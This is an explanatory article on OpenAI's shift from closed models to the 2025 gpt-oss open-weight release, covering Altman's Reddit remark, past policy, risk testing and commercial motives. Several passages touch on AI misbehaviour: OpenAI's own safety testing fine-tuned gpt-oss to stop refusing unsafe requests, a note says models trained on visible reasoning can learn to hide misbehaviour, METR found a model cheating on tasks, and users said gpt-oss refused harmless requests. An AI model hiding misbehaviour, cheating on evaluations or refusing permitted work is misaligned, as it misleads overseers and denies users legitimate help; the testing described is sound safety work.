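# Sam Altman's "wrong side of history" remark and OpenAI's return to open-weight models

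## What did Altman say in January 2025, and what had OpenAI's policy been?

On Friday 31 January 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and five colleagues spent an hour answering users' questions on the discussion site Reddit. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without relying on its maker. Altman replied that yes, the company was discussing it, and that "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that the matter was "not our current highest priority". Sherrer (2025), in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, reprinted the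 exchange in full. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Altman committed OpenAI to very little in his reply. He was giving his own view of what the company had done in the past. He named no model or date, and didn't say whether he meant the company's best systems or its old ones. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, added underneath that OpenAI had done this "in the past with previous models" and was considering doing more of it, with "No final decisions yet though!" Some reporters took Weil to mean that OpenAI might give away models it had already superseded, which is a possible reading of his words but not the only one.

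The word "here" is also ambiguous because it refers back to a question about both publishing research and releasing weights. A company can publish a paper on how it built a model without releasing the weights, or release the weights with almost no explanation. Altman went on to mention open source, which suggests he mainly meant the weights, but he had just said yes to both.

The headlines left out most of this. The news agency AFP's report, published by Fortune as *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), opened with an unqualified present-tense statement about the company, though AFP quoted the reservations further down. TechCrunch's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, combined the reservations with Altman's answer to a different question, about a Chinese competitor, in a single quotation. Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has been on "the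 wrong side of history"* included both reservations in its very long headline, along with a "dire need" that Altman had not mentioned.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of weights. The program turns the text so far into numbers, then uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions, so nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights. Someone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware and train it further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

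A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or licensed hosts. Users reach it through a product like ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly, an "open-source" model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, but Altman and most reporters use the term more loosely, to mean open-weight. When Altman announced a coming "open-source" model that spring, Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would keep the training data private, as Meta and the French company Mistral do with their open models.

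The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or change the model at any time, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. For example, OpenAI (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models themselves without any contact with OpenAI. Users who have the weights can also often remove the built-in safeguards. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can stop offering the file but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

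### OpenAI's policy from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company. In the founding post, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. They made no promise about weights. Elon Musk, who co-chaired the organisation with Altman, had a broader aim. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), he described recruiting Sutskever to what he envisioned as an open-source nonprofit that would be a counterweight to Google. Altman's admission therefore concerns a soft written commitment to share research, and an expectation about weights that at least one founder held but the founding post did not spell out.

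OpenAI had begun to weaken its commitment to publish by 2018. In its Charter, a statement of principles from that year, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

GPT-2 was the first real test of OpenAI's policy. It had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent paragraphs, which was new. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset because people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations at scale. It released a much smaller version instead, and said this was an experiment and that it was not sure the decision was right. Larger versions followed in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recorded several attempts by outsiders to replicate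 GPT-2 during those months, some of them wholly or partly successful.

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next size down, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do, and the same kind of reasoning came up again with gpt-oss. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had also successfully fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI published the weights anyway, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said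 that the model was probably "totally safe" and that he regrets some of the language of 2019.

In 2020, OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: revenue would pay for its research, the models were too large for most outsiders to run, and an API let it respond to misuse, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Both commercial and safety reasons favored an API, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision. OpenAI kept its flagship language models closed but still published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Altman also told the board in an October 2022 email that he wanted to release a small language model. Willison (2026) quoted the email after it came out in court.

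By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was also withholding details of its research. Its 98-page technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with Vincent for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Asked why OpenAI had moved away from sharing, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if you believe artificial general intelligence will at some point be enormously powerful, open-sourcing it makes no sense, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

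Within two years, Sutskever, who had signed the 2015 post, said OpenAI's early openness had been a mistake, and Altman, another founder, said the same of its later closure. Their positions conflict less than the quotations suggest, because Sutskever was arguing mainly from systems that did not exist yet. In the same interview, he treated competition and safety as separate reasons against openness and said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. A month later, in a talk at Stanford University, he said that open models keep power from concentrating among the people who build them. But he also called open-sourcing powerful future models irresponsible, while acknowledging that current capabilities were not that high, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Altman never said in the Reddit session that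 OpenAI should release an extremely powerful model.

Critics of the GPT-4 decision mostly objected to the missing information. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not judge where the model would fail. Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in the idea that wider study of models helps people develop safeguards, and pointed to the access OpenAI gave selected academics.

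OpenAI last gave a full account of its policy before the Reddit session in its March 2024 comment to the US agency. It described open weights and API access as two tools and said the best American AI ecosystem would have both. It also wrote that the loss of control that comes with open weights had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. By OpenAI's own assessment, then, the danger that would justify withholding weights had not yet arrived. That weakens the case that safety alone kept GPT-4 closed, and it fits Sutskever's ranking from a year earlier. The closed policy can still be defended as a precaution, and the hackers are a fair example of what it achieved.

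### The DeepSeek week

The competition had changed by January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Anyone could download its weights. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several mathematics, science and coding tests and had cost far less to develop. DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart. Investors had bought technology stocks on the assumption that leading AI requires vast spending on chips and data centres, and they now doubted it. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* put the fall in technology stocks at $1 trillion.

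The claim about DeepSeek's low cost was less certain than the market's reaction suggests. Windows Central contrasted the widely repeated $6 million training figure with a report that DeepSeek had spent up to $1.6 billion. Both figures could be roughly right, because the larger one includes the company's stock of chips and its operating costs.

DeepSeek came up repeatedly in the Reddit session. VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* reported the bluntest exchange, in which a user asked how R1 changed OpenAI's plans. "It's a very good model!" Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI would make better ones but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He also promised to show users more of the reasoning steps that OpenAI's models had kept hidden, and credited R1 for the change. He did not credit R1 for his view on open weights, and his reply about the wrong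 side of history did not mention DeepSeek, but the timing makes a connection very likely, and most of the press assumed one. In the Stratechery interview six weeks later, he attributed DeepSeek's popularity mostly to its visible reasoning and to its offering a top model in a free product, neither of which depends on the weights being public.

OpenAI had other reasons to care how it looked that week. It was accusing DeepSeek of having trained on ChatGPT's output in violation of its terms of use, and some people mocked the complaint because OpenAI was itself being sued over its training data. TechCrunch reported that the company was also trying to win favor in Washington and preparing one of the largest funding rounds in history. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, had filed two lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had betrayed its founding mission. It was at least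 unusual for Altman to volunteer that the company had been wrong about openness while Musk was suing it.

### First reactions

U-Zyn Chua, a software engineer who favours open models, also mentioned the lawsuit in *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*. He hoped "for the sake of humanity" that the trend towards open models would last, but was less sure OpenAI could join it. He wrote that Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere, while AI is all OpenAI has and its customers can switch to a rival at almost no cost. He also thought DeepSeek was getting too much credit, since Meta's Llama had popularised open weights in early 2023.

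Others did not believe him. Under a post by the blogger Manton Reece, the writer and technologist Anil Dash commented that Altman was "always playing both sides of everything", and pointedly asked who might be in charge and able to make such a decision. The criticism is fair, because "Not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" is an odd thing for the company's chief executive to say. Slashdot's readers were harsher, and several took the remark for public relations. One said that old models were no use to open-source developers, who would much rather have a small new one that runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

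The angriest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction, and thinks OpenAI is right to keep its best models closed. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, he called Altman's answer "catastrophically bad". He argued that telling people they are on the wrong side of history threatens them with whoever will hold power later and gives them no reason to think the other side is right. He also thought the answer was a tactical mistake. In his view, Altman was condemning something OpenAI would have to go on doing, because opening its leading models would be "existentially risky", ruin the business and damage national security, and the US government would probably step in anyway. He predicted that advocates of open models would now quote the line back at everyone who argued for caution, and that no partial release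 would satisfy them.

But Mowshowitz did not object to Weil's answer. He wrote that releasing some past models was clearly good for OpenAI and for the world, and that the company could probably have done more of it. He worried about releasing the leading models, which Altman had not offered to do.

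## What did OpenAI release in August 2025, and how did it judge the risk?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two new models it had trained for public release. They were neither the previous models Kevin Weil had spoken of giving away nor the leading ones Mowshowitz had feared OpenAI would release. Both were somewhat weaker than o3, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, and within days the company also released GPT-5, a stronger closed model.

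Altman had announced the plan on X on 31 March. *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Singh, Reuters) reported that OpenAI would first consult developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, since it still had "some decisions to make". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman also promised the same risk evaluation that OpenAI gives its closed models, plus "extra work" because people would modify the open-weight model after release.

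OpenAI first aimed to release the model at the end of June. That month, The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that Altman had moved the release to later in the summer, saying the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time. On Friday 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted his post, which said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted his colleague Aidan Clark, who wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model as it does its old closed models.

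Some people doubted Altman's explanation. On the same day, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion weights, and Gizmodo reported speculation that OpenAI feared being outshone. One developer had heard that OpenAI found a big problem just before launch. OpenAI confirmed neither story. Altman's reason is hard to check because he didn't say which tests remained, though the testing OpenAI published in August was substantial.

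### The two models

Both models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model therefore uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights per token. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but the computer must still hold all the weights in memory. OpenAI compressed most of them to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor and the smaller one on a good laptop. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The mathematics and science scores are for the models at their highest reasoning setting.

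| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Weights active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, no tools) | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, no tools) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), right answers | 16.8% | 6.7% |
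| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), wrong answers | 78.2% | 91.4% |

The models handle only text. They come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with few conditions, though OpenAI did not release the training data or methods. Users can read the models' reasoning steps in full. OpenAI did not train those steps to look good, because a model trained that way can learn to hide its misbehaviour.

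OpenAI made slightly bolder claims in its announcement than in the model card. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the larger model matches or exceeds o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI was then selling, at competition coding, general problem solving and tool use. In the model card, OpenAI wrote only that the model "approaches" o4-mini and surpasses the older o3-mini. It compared the smaller model to o3-mini. On factual questions, both gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini, which got 23.4% right. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world, and noted that web search helps.

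Users noticed the same imbalance. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called the models "very impressive" and said he had not expected open models to come so close to o4-mini. Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter covers open models, titled his review "OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)". Another newsletter, Interconnected, welcomed the release but described open-sourcing "something, anything" as a rather low bar. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, collected many complaints that the models had very little knowledge outside mathematics, science and code, made things up and refused harmless requests. Bad installations may have caused some of the disappointment. One tester, Håvard Ihle, saw the larger model's score on his benchmark rise from 35.5% to 40.2% when he switched hosting companies.

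Newer models have since far surpassed both. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its lowest estimate, according to eWeek (2026), was that the model could complete tasks that take people up to 11.3 hours. That estimate counted every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure.

### The threshold and the comparison

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The version then in force, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background in the field meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably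 well-defended target. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI may release a model rated High only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Most of those safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so a High rating would have made it very hard to justify releasing gpt-oss under that rule.

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, as released, did not reach High in any category. Because attackers could modify the model, the company also asked whether they could fine-tune it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. It then asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

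The comparison with other open models is about marginal risk, as was OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2. If a free model already gives amateurs some dangerous help, another free model of equal ability adds little risk, however dangerous that help is. The High threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which does not change when a competitor releases a model. A model could therefore exceed the threshold and still add almost no marginal risk.

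The OpenAI team that ran the tests wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publication. This reasoning is odd, because a company that can't take a model back has at least as much reason to worry about the total danger. Mowshowitz nonetheless thought that combining an absolute limit with a relative one was the right rule, provided that different answers would really have stopped the release.

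### Attacking its own model

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what an attacker could achieve. They called this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had expert staff, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI first trained a near-final version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made two specialised versions. It trained one on biology, with expert data and a web browser, and added material on finding errors in laboratory procedures because the model had been weakest there in early experiments. It trained the other on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. For comparison, it used o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528,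 Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology version beat the human expert baseline on long-form written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but it did worse on practical laboratory work. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a published procedure. OpenAI also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. No model reached the test's threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

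The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, on which the biology version averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The summary that it "underperforms" o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's scores. According to OpenAI, however, SecureBio's wider assessment also rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

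The results against the open models were mixed. The tuned version was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its score was too close to those of all three open models to show a clear difference. Both the tuned version and gpt-oss before the malicious training were clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. They concluded that gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier.

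The July delay gave OpenAI stronger evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 came out on the day Altman announced the delay, and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared while the tests were under way. OpenAI added both to the comparison and relied on them in the model card to argue that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If it had launched in mid-July, it would have had to base that argument largely on DeepSeek R1-0528, which the tuned gpt-oss had beaten. The measured marginal risk fell within weeks because other companies released new models, which is one reason to doubt how firmly a marginal-risk test can limit later releases.

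The hacking version was less worrying. On professional-level puzzles it improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed about three points below o3. The team estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That might not stop a well-funded group working offline, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed the failures mostly on poor general skills, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. More training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

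They also checked one of OpenAI's own precautions. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way. The team found this slightly reassuring, since it may mean that attackers would gain little by putting the material back. But it also means that cutting the data had not made the model noticeably less capable.

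OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the malicious training.

### What outsiders reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test and tried the hacking version with better supporting software.

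OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations. It would not rerun every test with software that takes the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It would not combine the scores of open and closed models to see whether an open model could answer questions a closed one refuses, because closed models hardly ever refused these mostly harmless test questions. It also kept ProtocolQA among its criteria, although a reviewer had argued that the test covers real troubleshooting poorly.

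Keeping ProtocolQA seemed cautious, but METR (2025) pointed out in its review that it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. The case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore depended heavily on laboratory troubleshooting, where results from TroubleshootingBench later supported the same conclusion.

METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR rated this request as only partly met and its other five urgent recommendations as met. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, probably because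 OpenAI counted the request for criteria as adopted. Outsiders can check the test scores, but without the thresholds they can't check whether those scores justify a rating of "below High".

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results it sent with the draft came from a trial run on o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR wrote that this changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one.

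### How much the tests can bear

OpenAI chose the reviewers, tests and thresholds for assessing a model it wanted to release, but it published enough for others to criticize its work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised it for doing the fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback and listing the feedback it had rejected. David Manheim, who opposes releasing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", but called that a very low bar. Mowshowitz, who quoted both, wrote that Meta and DeepSeek had never visibly asked such questions before a release.

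OpenAI attacked the model in only two areas. It left out AI that speeds up AI research because it judged that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and that a little more training would not change that. This was reasonable for a model that did no better than o3 or o4-mini on the relevant tests. Mowshowitz's main worry was distillation, in which other companies train their own models on gpt-oss's output, and neither the threshold nor the comparison covered it. He expected Chinese developers to learn OpenAI's methods from the visible reasoning, and thought OpenAI had "made a huge mistake releasing these models" even if nobody used them to cause harm directly.

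Later tools could also make the same weights more capable, so OpenAI had to judge in August 2025 what people might do with gpt-oss years later. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques on the hacking version, and none added more than four points. But they acknowledged that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that better software or further training on biology might raise the scores. OpenAI wrote in the model card that its hacking results were probably lower bounds.

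Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less sure that o3 was below the High threshold. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he gave gpt-oss about a 25% chance of counting as High in this area in retrospect, and o3 a 35% chance. Showing that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was below the threshold, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but considered the total level of risk more important. His guess, based on little data, was that the release would cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still tentatively supported the release because he thought it would save more lives in the longer term.

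One commenter on his post thought the models posed almost no risk, because they did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones. Another, who had worked in a lab, doubted that anyone knew the risk, since written tests can't measure manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample. That objection applies to all the biology results, including the reassuring ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, and that several scores were too noisy to rank models with confidence.

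OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss, and promised to publish the validated findings. The contest opened when gpt-oss was released, so its findings could only influence decisions about later open models. Adler also wanted the fine-tuning tests to go further. He wrote that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had failed to do so, and had quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he pointed out the failure.

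## Why did OpenAI change course, and has it kept to it?

Altman gave his clearest explanation for gpt-oss in August 2025, soon after its release. He told reporters that if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have ended up "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He called this one factor in the decision: "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large." NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances* cited CNBC for these remarks, and Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025) also quoted them.

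The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having influenced Altman. He made his Reddit remark days after DeepSeek released R1, and he announced an open model two months later. NDTV also listed Kimi K2 among the models that influenced him, but Moonshot released it more than three months after that announcement, so it can only have strengthened a decision he had already made.

He had practical reasons to worry. Developers who download a model build products and tools around it, and the more they build, the less they want to switch. If most start with a Chinese model, OpenAI loses possible customers and the United States loses some influence over how people use AI. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, thought the open release might matter more than GPT-5, which came out the same week.

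### Principle and demand

At the launch, Altman talked mostly about principle. He said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and was excited for the world to build on American technology "based on democratic values, available for free to all". Goldman (2025) quoted both statements in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years so it can stop*. Altman didn't explain what makes a model democratic. Presumably he meant, at least in part, that Chinese developers have to follow their government's censorship rules.

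Altman had used this language before DeepSeek became famous. According to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026), he set out the argument most fully in a 2024 Washington Post article, which argued that either the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their own power. So he didn't invent the principle to justify gpt-oss. But the principle doesn't require releasing weights, because a company can also spread the benefits of AI through a free app or a cheap API. OpenAI kept all its leading language models closed in 2024, when Altman was already making this argument, so the principle doesn't explain why the company changed its mind in early 2025.

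OpenAI also told reporters that it was giving users what they wanted. There was certainly demand for open models. A business that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there, adapt the model, and avoid depending on a supplier that may raise prices or withdraw the product. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models give Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, more control and can cost less. Users had wanted such models for years, but by 2025 they could get good ones from China, which gave OpenAI more reason to meet the demand. Demand and Chinese competition are therefore hard to separate as motives.

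OpenAI's safety team had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models to show that the release added little risk. But Goldman reported that at the launch briefing OpenAI declined to compare the models' general performance, and said that others could test them and "make up their own minds". A company trying to win developers back from Chinese models would normally want to show that its own was better, so OpenAI may not have been confident that it was.

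### The email of October 2022

The best evidence for a commercial motive is an email about open-source strategy that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before R1. He wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a London start-up that had just become famous for its open image generator.

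Altman then gave the board two general reasons for such a release. It would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in 2026 as evidence in Musk v. Altman, and Willison reproduced the passage.

The reasoning is that a start-up with a model about as good as GPT-3 might attract developers, and then investors. If OpenAI gives away an equally good model, developers have less reason to choose the start-up and investors less reason to back it. OpenAI loses little as long as it is selling something better, and GPT-3 was already more than two years old by then.

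Altman's first reason could also be about safety, since someone who worries about careless releases might want to discourage other companies from making them. However, publishing an equally capable model is an odd way to do that. The second reason is much harder to read as anything but an attempt to keep competitors out.

His colleagues discussed open source in similar terms that year. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reproduced text messages in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible, and expected this to help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition in the long term.

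A few months after sending that message, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research. But he was defending the secrecy around GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, whereas the model the company had considered releasing in 2022 was weaker. Competition could justify both keeping the best model closed and giving an older one away, and he seems to have accepted both arguments.

The email shows that Altman saw the commercial uses of open weights long before he said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and that he was willing to cite them to his board as reasons for a release. It doesn't prove that OpenAI released gpt-oss for the same reasons. OpenAI never released the model Altman proposed, and the market had changed by 2025. A free model could still take some users from DeepSeek and Qwen's maker, Alibaba, but it was too late to stop either company from getting started.

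### What OpenAI kept back

gpt-oss followed the pattern of the 2022 proposal: it was useful, free and weaker than what OpenAI sold. OpenAI published the weights but kept its training data and methods, along with the designs of its leading models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote before the launch that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components in the architecture. Anyone who studied the file would therefore find a good model made from parts that other developers already understood.

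Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that OpenAI had two opposing aims, to protect its business and to be as useful to the public as possible. He thought gpt-oss was "by definition the best they can do" given both.

This may also explain why OpenAI trained new models to release, although Kevin Weil had talked about releasing old ones. Releasing GPT-4's weights would have revealed its size and structure, which OpenAI had refused to disclose in 2023. With gpt-oss, OpenAI could decide from the start what outsiders would learn.

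The release still had downsides for OpenAI. It was giving away a model close to o4-mini, which it charged for, and Mowshowitz's worry about distillation applies even if the architecture is ordinary. But OpenAI had GPT-5 ready to sell within days, and customers who wanted its best model still had to pay for it. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary" to its other products. That is a fair description, and it makes the release look much less like a sacrifice.

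Altman gives Chinese competition as the main reason, and the timing supports him. Commercial motives best explain the kind of model OpenAI released. Principle may well have made the decision easier, but gpt-oss would have been much the same without it.

### Releases since August 2025

If OpenAI had changed its mind about openness, we would expect it to keep releasing open-weight models. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a content policy that the user writes. Websites can use them to moderate posts, but they are specialised versions of the same two models, not a new generation.

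OpenAI has not followed gpt-oss with a stronger general-purpose open model. In 2026 SiliconANGLE still named only gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as OpenAI's open-weight models, and described the company's most powerful models as "entirely closed source". GPT-2 was the last flagship language model whose weights OpenAI published. Every flagship from GPT-3 to the GPT-6 series remains closed, including those OpenAI has long since replaced.

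This is consistent with what Altman told Reddit users, that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy but that it was not the highest priority. It is harder to reconcile with his explanation in August 2025. If OpenAI wanted to stop the world from building on Chinese models, one release could not do that for long. Chinese companies kept releasing better models, and by July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was competing with the best American models, while gpt-oss was nearly a year old.

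### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open models. On 17 July Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as "Head of Strategic Futures", posted a long comment on X. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes much of it.

Ball praised Kimi K3 and did not think copying from American models could explain how good it was. He was surprised that China allowed companies to publish models this capable, though he said he "might be fine" with open weights at this level of marginal risk. His main objection was economic. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, because "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex", or spending on chips and data centres. Companies fund that spending by selling access to their models. If customers can get something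 nearly as good for free, the companies earn less and investors put up less for the next generation. Ball thought this would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called a "dystopian hellscape".

Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) soon reported the phrase with a different meaning, saying that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. In the passage Dellinger quoted, Ball was describing AI provided by the state, whichever country the models came from.

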